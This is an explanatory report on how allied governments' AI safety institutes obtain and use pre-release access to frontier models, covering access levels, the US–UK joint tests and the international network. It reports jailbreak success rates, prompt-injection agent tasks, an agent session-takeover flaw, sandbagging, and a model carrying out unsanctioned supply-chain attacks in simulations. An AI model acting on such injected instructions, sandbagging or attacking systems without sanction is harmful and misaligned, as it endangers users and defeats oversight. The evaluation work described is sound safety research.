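# Sharing unreleased frontier AI models with allied governments' safety institutes

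## What it means to give a foreign government access to an unreleased AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies, most of them American, build these models, and since 2023 several have let government testers examine new models before releasing them to the public. Some of these testers work for foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has access to leading models before their release, and by September 2026 the European Union's cybersecurity agency was testing an American model that was not available to the public.

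An ally has good reason to want access to a model before its release. A model that can find flaws in widely used software can find them in a British hospital's computers as well as an American one's, and British law may have little power over a company in San Francisco. Private firms cannot do all the testing. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argues that only governments can run evaluations on national-security questions, because these require very sensitive knowledge.

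"Access" can mean a login that expires within a week or the ability to inspect all of the model's internals. The ally may want to study the model or use it in its own work.

### Weights, and why developers withhold models

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until it predicts text well and follows instructions. The weights are most of what the developer gets for its enormous spending on computing. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other hardware, without the developer's filters or logs. They can also train it further, and nobody can recall the copy. Developers of closed models therefore keep the weights on servers they control and let customers use the model through an interface that receives questions and returns answers. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so after release there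 is little about access left to negotiate.

A withheld model is one that its developer has not released to the public. The developer may release it later, share it only with chosen organisations, or never release it. Every model is withheld while its developer finishes testing it, and some are withheld for longer because the developer worries about misuse. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, traces the practice back to 2019, when OpenAI released its early text generator GPT-2 in stages and its policy director, Jack Clark, spoke of disinformation and propaganda. In 2026 the worry was hacking. From June, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a limited number of approved partners, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

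RUSI also gives a less flattering reading, that announcing a model too dangerous to sell raises investors' expectations. A company can be motivated by both caution and marketing. An outside government can't tell them apart by reading the announcement, which is a decent reason to want to examine the model itself.

### Testing a model and using it

Access for testing is permission to examine a model to learn what it can do and how it behaves. In a typical result, published in September 2026, the AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through the software or suppliers it depends on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The developer can use such findings to retrain the model, and a government can use them to warn people who are about to deploy it, but testing alone doesn't make any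 computer in Britain safer. It also concentrates the risk in a few people, who need access only briefly but are trying to make the model behave as badly as it can.

Access for use is permission to put the model to work. Under Anthropic's Project Glasswing, defenders use a restricted model to find and repair vulnerabilities in their own systems. The benefit is direct and grows with every organisation that joins, but the security risk grows too. More people hold credentials, and for longer, and an intruder could use the model to find the same flaws. A bank left outside the programme can also fairly complain that its rivals are patching their systems while it waits.

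RUSI sorts access by whether it goes to governments, independent evaluators, or the defenders who repair software. For an allied state, I would sort by purpose first, because the state may want its safety institute to examine a model and its cyber agency to use it, and a developer can sensibly grant one request and refuse the other.

In September 2026, an EU spokesman said that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5. Testing the model is more limited than using it to secure Europe's networks.

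### How deep a tester can look

Software security testers have long distinguished between black-box, grey-box and white-box access, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) applies the terms to AI. With black-box access, a tester can send queries and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals or some influence over them, and white-box access gives full access to them, including the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) uses these terms to define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which also take into account what the developer explains and how much time the tester has. Each level includes everything in the one before.

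| Level | What the tester can do | What the developer explains | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query the model; read its written reasoning; try versions from different points in training or without safety training; switch filters on and off | System prompt (the model's standing instructions), available tools, sensitive topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance | At least 20 business days |
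| AL2 (grey-box) | Train the model further on the tester's own data; change how it picks words; see log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Evaluation methods in detail, tool configurations, sampling settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | Read and change internal states; see gradients; train with a custom objective; inspect the filters directly | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

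Asking questions, as testers do at AL1, is a slow way to find rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, a tester who asks a thousand times still has a 37 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of never seeing it. AL2 helps by giving testers log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words or word fragments. Adding these up along a written answer gives the logarithm of the probability of that whole answer, so a tester can measure the probability of an answer too rare to turn up by asking. But the sum covers only one exact wording, and a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways, so testers still have to sample the model's answers.

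Fine-tuning, which is further training on the tester's own examples, can bring out an ability that the model did not show when asked. It therefore gives a better estimate of the most that a determined misuser could get from the model.

At AL3 the tester also sees activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally while it handles a question, and gradients, which measure how a result would change if those numbers or the weights changed slightly. These can help reveal sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The evidence for this comes from open models. Charnock and colleagues reported that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

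Testers can look inside a model without having a copy of it. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which testers run any analysis they like through an interface that does not let them copy the weights. An ally could in principle get most of the benefit of AL3 while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

Actual access has been more limited. Black-box access is typical of current third-party evaluations, according to Brundage and colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which on time alone falls short of AL1. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have also given AISI and its American counterpart details of how their safeguards work, known vulnerabilities and the scores that their filters assign. Some of this information belongs to AL2, so real arrangements mix levels. Papers also define the levels differently.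 Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), adopt the same three levels but put the model's raw reasoning at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put it at AL1. A government and a developer that agree on a level would still do well to list exactly what access it includes.

At AL1, a tester may receive a version of the model with the safety filters switched off, or one that was never trained to refuse. There is good reason for this, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model can't do something or merely won't. American government testers frequently get models with reduced or absent safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But a model that answers anything is dangerous in the wrong hands even if its inside stays hidden, and the three levels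 don't reflect this danger because they measure how much of the inside a tester sees.

### The institutions involved

The developer trains the model, holds the weights and, by default, chooses who gets access. Its home government, in practice the US government, can overrule that choice, for instance through export controls.

The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. By October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

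The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in February 2025. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its mission as giving governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems".

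The European Commission's AI Office in Brussels supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act and has legal powers to request information and evaluate models. ENISA, based in Greece, works on network defence and does not supervise AI developers. ENISA had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, before it got access to Mythos 5.

Signals-intelligence agencies intercept communications, break into foreign networks, and help protect their own country's networks. The American agency is the National Security Agency, and the British one is GCHQ. GCHQ's defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, supported the work described in the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

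### Testers and regulators

The British government set AISI up to be easy for companies to work with. Its founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator", takes no responsibility for release decisions and will not certify any system as safe. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because the Commission can fine companies that break the rules. Their reluctance is understandable, since a weakness they could discuss fixing with AISI could become evidence if they showed it to the AI Office. ENISA's success in getting Mythos 5 fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a cybersecurity agency was the natural place to send a model known for hacking.

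When a government tests a model by invitation, the developer decides when and for how long. A tester without legal powers can't insist on more time or deeper access, and has no remedy if the invitations stop.

The distinction is also less clear than it looks, because institutes belong to governments. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also administers export controls. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISI officials had been reporting informally to a White House office. A developer that shows a model to a tester with no power to punish may therefore also be showing it to a government with many ways to punish the developer.

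### What is in dispute

Under the voluntary agreements, each developer decides who tests its models, one contract at a time. The White House now wants a say too, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 and had not published it by the following month. Allied governments had to guess at terms that might determine their own access.

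The order in which governments test a model also matters, because a late tester can only report dangers already in circulation, rather than influence the release. An executive order of June 2026 provides for developers to voluntarily let the American government preview the most capable models before anyone else outside the company. In September the White House wanted American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models to come before AISI's tests (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By 11 October it was reversing a block on British testing, according to press reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

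The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for "appropriate" access without defining how deep that access should be. Charnock and colleagues think developers can clearly provide AL2 access today. But they were writing about outside evaluators in general, and some of the safeguards they recommend, such as non-disclosure agreements, are probably harder to enforce against a foreign state than against a small research firm.

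Governments must also decide who should see the test findings. Britain promised in 2023 to share AISI's results with other countries where this could be done safely, while the American centre has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Publishing findings informs everyone, including attackers, but keeping them secret leaves uninvolved allies uninformed. If a test reveals a flaw in widely used software, a signals-intelligence agency that learns of it has a reason to get the flaw fixed and a reason to keep it secret.

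## 2023 to 2025: voluntary promises and the US–UK testing partnership

Foreign access to unreleased models began as an informal promise. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and each agreed to let British officials test new models before release. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that no other government had such an agreement. A few weeks later Sunak announced that the companies had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

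Officials had negotiated that wording with the companies, but nobody had settled what it meant. It could have meant a copy of the weights on a government computer secure enough for questions about nuclear secrets, or just a link to a model on the developer's servers. Britain asked for the weights. The companies refused, because they had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft and expected other governments, democratic or not, to ask for them too. A chat interface soon proved to be enough for the tests Britain had in mind, so the government dropped the request, and officials privately conceded that they should never have made it.

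When tests ran on a company's servers, the company's staff could watch them. Some researchers worried that a developer who saw the questions could adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour during testing. TIME reports that, as a compromise, the companies kept no logs of the British tests and individual testers did not have to identify themselves. This protected the tests but weakened security somewhat, since a developer without logs is less likely to notice that someone has stolen a tester's login.

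### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley Park

In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The resulting testing agreement is a chair's statement, meaning the host's account of what the participants accepted. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. They agreed that testers should assess the risks of new models before and after deployment, and that governments should collaborate on the testing.

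In the statement, developers accepted a responsibility to carry out safety testing, and governments accepted one for seeing that outside evaluations take place, but no company promised to hand over a model. The governments' responsibility covers only models "developed within their countries", and most frontier models are developed in the United States. Other governments could expect to hear the results where sharing was safe and appropriate. Another clause preserves governments' responsibility to protect their citizens wherever a model is deployed. Washington and London could each have quoted this text in the 2026 dispute over who tests first.

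The UK government told the press that under the plan, companies would no longer be solely responsible for judging the safety of frontier models. Sunak also announced that the companies would give governments early access to their models, but Perrigo (2023) wrote in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* that details were light.

### Reports of missing access in spring 2024

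Within six months the promise was in doubt, as Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given AISI any model before release and that only Google DeepMind had. The AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the report added that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving AISI any time to test it first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

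Meta objected more pointedly. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. His objection raises a difficulty for any ally. If Britain may have a few weeks with each new model, Japan and France can ask for the same, and a developer has to run the tests at the same time or delay the release.

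It is harder to say how badly the companies had behaved. Politico relied partly on unnamed sources, and in May 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing. That is compatible with Politico's account, since a company can negotiate for months without handing anything over. TIME later supported Politico's account of Google DeepMind. Three people told the magazine that AISI had tested Gemini Ultra before its launch, and two of them said the test found no significant new risks. The companies had no contract to break, but they had fallen short of what Sunak told the public they had committed to.

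Anthropic soon changed its position, and in June 2024 it wrote in the model card for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the document that accompanies a release) that AISI had tested a near-final version and shared the results with the American institute. A forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes this passage and argues that AISI probably had only shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. This is a reasonable guess, but it relies on what Anthropic did not say.

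### The memorandum of April 2024

Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. Donelan told MPs in *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024) that the memorandum would help the institutes follow through on the Bletchley commitments.

The official summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), is short, and its operative phrase is "intend to". The institutes intend to:

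- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and processes
- carry out at least one joint test "on a publicly accessible model"
- collaborate on technical safety research
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information across all their activities, subject to national law and to contracts

Both governments also said they would seek similar partnerships with other countries and work on international testing standards.

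Neither side gets a right to the other's models. The summary doesn't mention unreleased models, and the one test it specifies is of a public model, which anybody can examine without special permission. Washington could not easily have promised more, because the models belonged to companies and the American institute did not yet have agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic.

The memorandum's reference to contracts limits sharing further. If a developer lets AISI test a model on condition that the findings stay in the UK, AISI can't pass them to the US institute under the memorandum, and the US institute is bound by the same kind of condition. So a developer could decide both which institute tested its model and who received the results.

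### The American agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the American institute announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that these agreements were not legally binding either.

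Britain was not a party, but NIST said that the American institute would give the companies feedback on safety improvements "in close collaboration with" its British partner. The British institute, AISI, had £100 million in public funding, about ten times the American institute's budget, but the British government had little jurisdiction over the companies. TIME judged that the Americans might be better placed to secure access on their own if necessary. In October 2024 President Biden told the American institute to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations.

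### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their first joint evaluation on 19 November. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms that both institutes had tested the model before release.

MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) more accurately called the "joint" work parallel testing. Each institute ran its own tests, and they helped each other with methods and interpretation. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists four techniques: sets of questions, tasks in which the model acts as an agent, close observation by experts, and attempts to defeat the safeguards. The institutes also ran the earlier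 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview for comparison, all of which were already public.

In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe how the agent tasks worked. The testers' software sent the model a task, a list of tools and a record of everything done so far. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it inside a sealed virtual computer and returned the output. This continued until the model finished or reached its limit. In the American hacking tests, the model had up to 100 messages per attempt and ten attempts per task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. This scoring is generous, but it suits hacking because an attacker can usually see whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't.

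Staff first practised on a separate set of tasks and fixed faults in their prompts and tools before running the full tests. They did all this during "a limited period of access", and neither institute has published the number of days. The AI Security Institute, describing its own methods, estimated that purely automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. It estimated that work that includes manual probing takes one to two weeks, and that full expert attacks or experiments with human volunteers can take several weeks. A developer that offers a week of access therefore largely determines what kind of test can be done.

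On biology, the American institute used 1,166 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. The model did clearly worse than human experts on laboratory protocols, cloning and reading figures. It matched them on reading tables and, when it could run Python code, slightly beat them on DNA and protein sequences. AISI also tested biology but withheld its findings. On hacking, the American institute used Cybench, a set of 40 public competition challenges. AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private to reduce the chance that they were in the model's training data. Sonnet solved most of the AISI tasks rated for a technical person without security training, and about a third of those rated for an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience. Every model failed the three tasks rated above apprentice level.

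The model's safeguards were easy to bypass. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. AISI tested the new Sonnet with a jailbreak it had built for the earlier one and left unchanged. On a public set of harmful questions, the model complied 77.8 per cent of the time, and within five tries it complied with 97.8 per cent of the questions. A simple template raised compliance with harmful agent tasks from 12.9 to 84.4 per cent. Some jailbreaks make a model less competent, so AISI also checked its main attack on graduate-level science questions. The model scored 60.1 per cent with the jailbreak and 60.6 per cent without it. The American institute got similar results with jailbreaks that were already public.

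This was probably the most useful part for Anthropic, since a developer can patch a specific attack. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release. But the published model was still vulnerable to these attacks, or at least the institutes thought determined users would get past its safeguards.

### The joint test of o1

The institutes tested o1 before OpenAI released it on 5 December 2024, and published the evaluation, their second joint one, on 18 December. They did not test its safeguards this time, but covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development. They also added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison models. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the American institute's hacking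 tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

The institutes received an unfinished version of o1. It lacked some of the safety measures planned for release, and it often garbled its output or failed to call tools properly. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that staff rewrote prompts, added ways for the agent to recover from errors and reran the full tests. The institutes warned that a version better adapted to using tools might score higher.

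The table gives the main scores from both tests, each with the best comparison model in brackets.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges, solved within ten attempts | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level | UK | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Hacking, apprentice level | UK | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning models (100% = best human result) | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
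| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The clearest gain was on Cybench, where o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved and three more, all in cryptography. (One line in the technical report gives o1's score on the apprentice tasks as 46 per cent, but the results chapter and NIST both give 36.) On biology, o1 was roughly level with the other models. When the American testers took its most frequent answer over 20 tries, it matched human experts on complex cloning problems. The testers also rewrote some sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, which suggests that multiple choice had inflated all the models' scores. AISI again withheld its biology results.

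### How much the scores could show

Many of the differences are tiny. On Cybench, Sonnet solved 13 of 40 challenges (32.5 per cent), and the best comparison model solved 14. On AISI's 14 apprentice tasks, the gap between 36 and 29 per cent is the difference between solving five tasks and solving four. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged this and published error margins, but a minister reading only the percentages could have thought the new model was much better at hacking.

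The tests also changed between the two reports. The American institute raised the message limit for the machine-learning tasks from 60 to 100, and AISI went from 14 apprentice tasks to 13. The upgraded Sonnet was the subject of the November report and a comparison model in the December one. Its score on the apprentice tasks rose from 36 to 46 per cent, and its score for improving machine-learning models fell from 57 to 49. A ten-point gap between o1 and Sonnet therefore means little, since Sonnet's own score could shift that much in a month.

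Faults in an unreleased model can look like lack of ability. In one group of tasks, the testers gave models tools designed to malfunction sometimes, and the models had to detect the malfunctions. The older o1-preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time and o1 24 per cent. Perhaps o1 was worse at this, or the trouble with tools that the testers had already reported may have lowered its score. The testers could not settle this by testing the finished version because it did not exist yet.

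Both reports warn against reading the results as an indication of whether a model is safe or appropriate to release. The institutes spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, tried only one agent design and expected users to find better techniques. Most of AISI's hacking tasks were at the two lowest skill levels, and none was at the level of a state. AISI also said it had too little time to assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. Because of these limits, the tests are better evidence that a model can do something than that it can't.

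The scores are now outdated. By May 2026 AISI had found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from the *New York Times*. But the joint tests showed that two governments could examine the same unreleased American model at about the same time and publish the results within weeks of its release. This went beyond the memorandum, which had specified only a test of a public model.

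The public did not see other exercises. *Our First Year*, written in November 2024 by AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models and carried out "several joint testing exercises" with the US government. It added that AISI can't publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

### New names and work on safeguards in 2025

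Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. When AISI changed its name, British ministers directed it towards crime and national security. In June, Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the American institute into CAISI. He kept it as the companies' main government contact for testing, but also asked it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. This put Britain in an odd position, because its testing partner was now meant to resist allies' rules that Washington thought excessive.

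The institutes' technical work focused increasingly on breaking safeguards. As described earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes unusually detailed information about filters and known weaknesses. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

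Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (staff who play the attacker), described the routine to the *New York Times* in 2026. His team had broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and passed on what it found. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," he said, as quoted in The Star. This kind of work depends less on timing than a capability test does, because a jailbreak found a month after release is still worth fixing, though it is better if the testers find it first.

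In 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, which would give developers clarity and the institute more power and independence. But AISI's legal position did not change. In May 2026 AISI still had no regulatory power, and its researchers received no information about how the leading models were trained.

### What the public could check

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included promises to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking these commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*). They made the accusation in an open letter published by PauseAI, a campaign group that wants AI development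 halted. The lawmakers could base their complaint on public evidence because anyone can see whether a report accompanied a release, but it's much harder to see whether a government tester had the model beforehand.

In January 2026, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let AISI test their most recent models before deployment. The MP assumed that Google DeepMind had done so with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister who replied on 14 January, declined to say. He wrote that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities, and that AISI publishes results where it can. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the exchange.

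Secrecy makes sense during a test, because naming the model could reveal an unannounced product. But the MP had asked about models already on sale. Confirming that AISI had seen them before release would have shown whether the companies were keeping the promise that Sunak announced in 2023, without revealing launch plans or test results. Without that confirmation, the public must rely on what developers choose to disclose and on leaks to journalists. If a model card doesn't mention AISI, a reader can't tell whether the developer refused access or simply left the test out.

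## 2024 to 2026: the international network of safety institutes

In November 2024, the US government launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. That same week, the American and British institutes published the results of their joint testing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two institutes had helped set up the network while they were testing the model. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

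The network grew out of a statement of intent that governments signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Italy and Germany also signed, but in September the US government confirmed that Kenya, rather than either country, would be the last initial member, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a think-tank paper written before the network's launch.

In their mission statement, the members described themselves as "technical organisations" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024)). The U.S. Department of Commerce listed four areas of cooperation: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and inclusion and information sharing. The list did not include access to models. The American institute became the first chair, and the members still had to discuss how to run the network.

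In the same announcement, the department set up a taskforce, made up entirely of American agencies, to test models for national-security risks such as help with nuclear or biological weapons. From the start, then, the United States kept its most sensitive testing within its own government, let Britain take part in some pre-release tests, and discussed methods with the whole network.

### A new name and a narrower purpose

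Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the title as the American and British institutes had already done. Britain became the network's coordinator. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, ministers attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and spoke mostly about public trust. NIST was blunter in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), saying that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would keep advocating for US interests in the network.

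The network spent 2026 writing guidance. In February members published eight points of agreement, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises. They agreed, for instance, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it and describe it well enough for others to repeat. In July they met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guide, on automated tests of language models. The guide is intended for third-party evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). All ten founding members were still listed as members that month, and they planned further guidance, particularly on AI agents.

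The network has published less joint testing. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for every joint testing exercise it had published by October 2026 and found three, the latest from July 2025 (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

### The three joint exercises

| Exercise | Members that ran models | Main models tested | Already public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Yes, open-weight |
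| February 2025: languages | Singapore, Japan, Australia | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Yes, open-weight |
| February 2025: hacking | UK | Mistral Large | Yes, open-weight |
| July 2025: fraud and data leaks | Singapore, France, South Korea | One closed-weight and one open-weight model, both unnamed | Open-weight model yes; closed-weight model not stated |
| July 2025: hacking | UK, Australia, EU AI Office | Two unnamed open-source models | Yes |

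The first exercise was a pilot to find out whether three institutes that gave the same test to the same model would get the same score. The organisers chose tests they knew were probably too easy, including maths problems for schoolchildren. The institutes' scores differed. On the maths problems, Singapore's first result was 89.9 per cent and the American one was 96.4 per cent. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the institutes exchanged code and logs to find the cause. They had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their software extracted the final answer from its text in different ways. After the fix, Singapore got 96.2 per cent.

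On a reading test, the American and British teams got different scores for Llama, and no bug explained the gap. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent time improving the instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. The British team used basic instructions and no reasoning step, and the model scored 73.3. Both are legitimate ways to test a model, but a minister who heard only the British score would not have known that it reflected the prompting as much as Llama's ability.

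In the second exercise, the members tested whether a model's safeguards work in languages other than English. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, into nine other languages, from French to Telugu. Singapore ran all the tests. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin ones on slightly different computing set-ups to see whether that changed the results. A separate model graded the answers, and native speakers checked the grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were generally slightly weaker in the other languages, within about 10 to 15 per cent of English, and that protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. The automated grader's performance was uneven, and it disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of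 Japanese answers and 15 per cent of Telugu ones.

Britain led the hacking part of that exercise. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench and on 13,000 prompts from a test France had built for its own use, with ten attempts at each task. Japan and South Korea translated hacking tasks, and the United States helped with the analysis, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

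The third exercise was the largest. The United States did not take part, and the nine other members tested models working as agents. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, and an agent passed by refusing them. Others were innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. An agent passed these by finishing the task safely. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 per cent for the closed-weight model and 23 per cent for the open-weight one. Both rates are poor, though clumsy tools and translations caused some of the failures.

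France varied the set-up by rewriting the grader's instructions and trying another model. South Korea changed the randomness of the closed-weight model's answers, which made no significant difference, and compared larger and smaller open models. The larger ones usually behaved more safely. The two grading models disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks and, in most categories, did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

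For the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office each ran the same baseline on Cybench and a second set of 79 tasks, then each changed different settings. Most changes had little effect. Doubling the text an agent could read and write on each task, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or fragments of words), produced almost no additional successes.

### Whether a withheld model has passed through the network

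Only the closed-weight models in the third exercise might have been unreleased, because anyone could already download the others. Many closed-weight models are on public sale, though, and the one tested as an agent was very probably public too. Seah and colleagues don't name it or give its release date, but they note that its developer advertises it as multilingual without listing the languages, which sounds like the documentation of a product on sale. Singapore and South Korea both ran it, and the published report mentions no special access.

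None of the network's published exercises is known to have involved an unreleased model. Members may have shared one privately, since governments don't publish everything they test. But the American and British institutes publicised their joint work on unreleased models within weeks of the models' release, and a first such exercise among ten governments would also have been worth announcing.

An open-weight model suited these exercises better than an unreleased one, so its use doesn't show that developers turned the network down. Each institute can run an identical copy, so differences in scores must come from the testers or their equipment, whereas a developer may alter an unfinished model during a test. Still, the American and British institutes led the pilot in the same autumn that they had access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, so they had the skill and contacts to test an unreleased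 model. They tested Claude as a pair, but used Llama when Singapore joined them.

### Why ten governments are harder than two

When a developer shares a model with the whole network, the model's security depends on the network's least secure member. Suppose, for illustration, that each institute has a 2 per cent chance each year of letting an intruder into its systems, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one institute is breached in a year is about 4 per cent with two institutes and 18 per cent with ten. The real figures are unknown and surely differ between members, so the developer would have to check each one.

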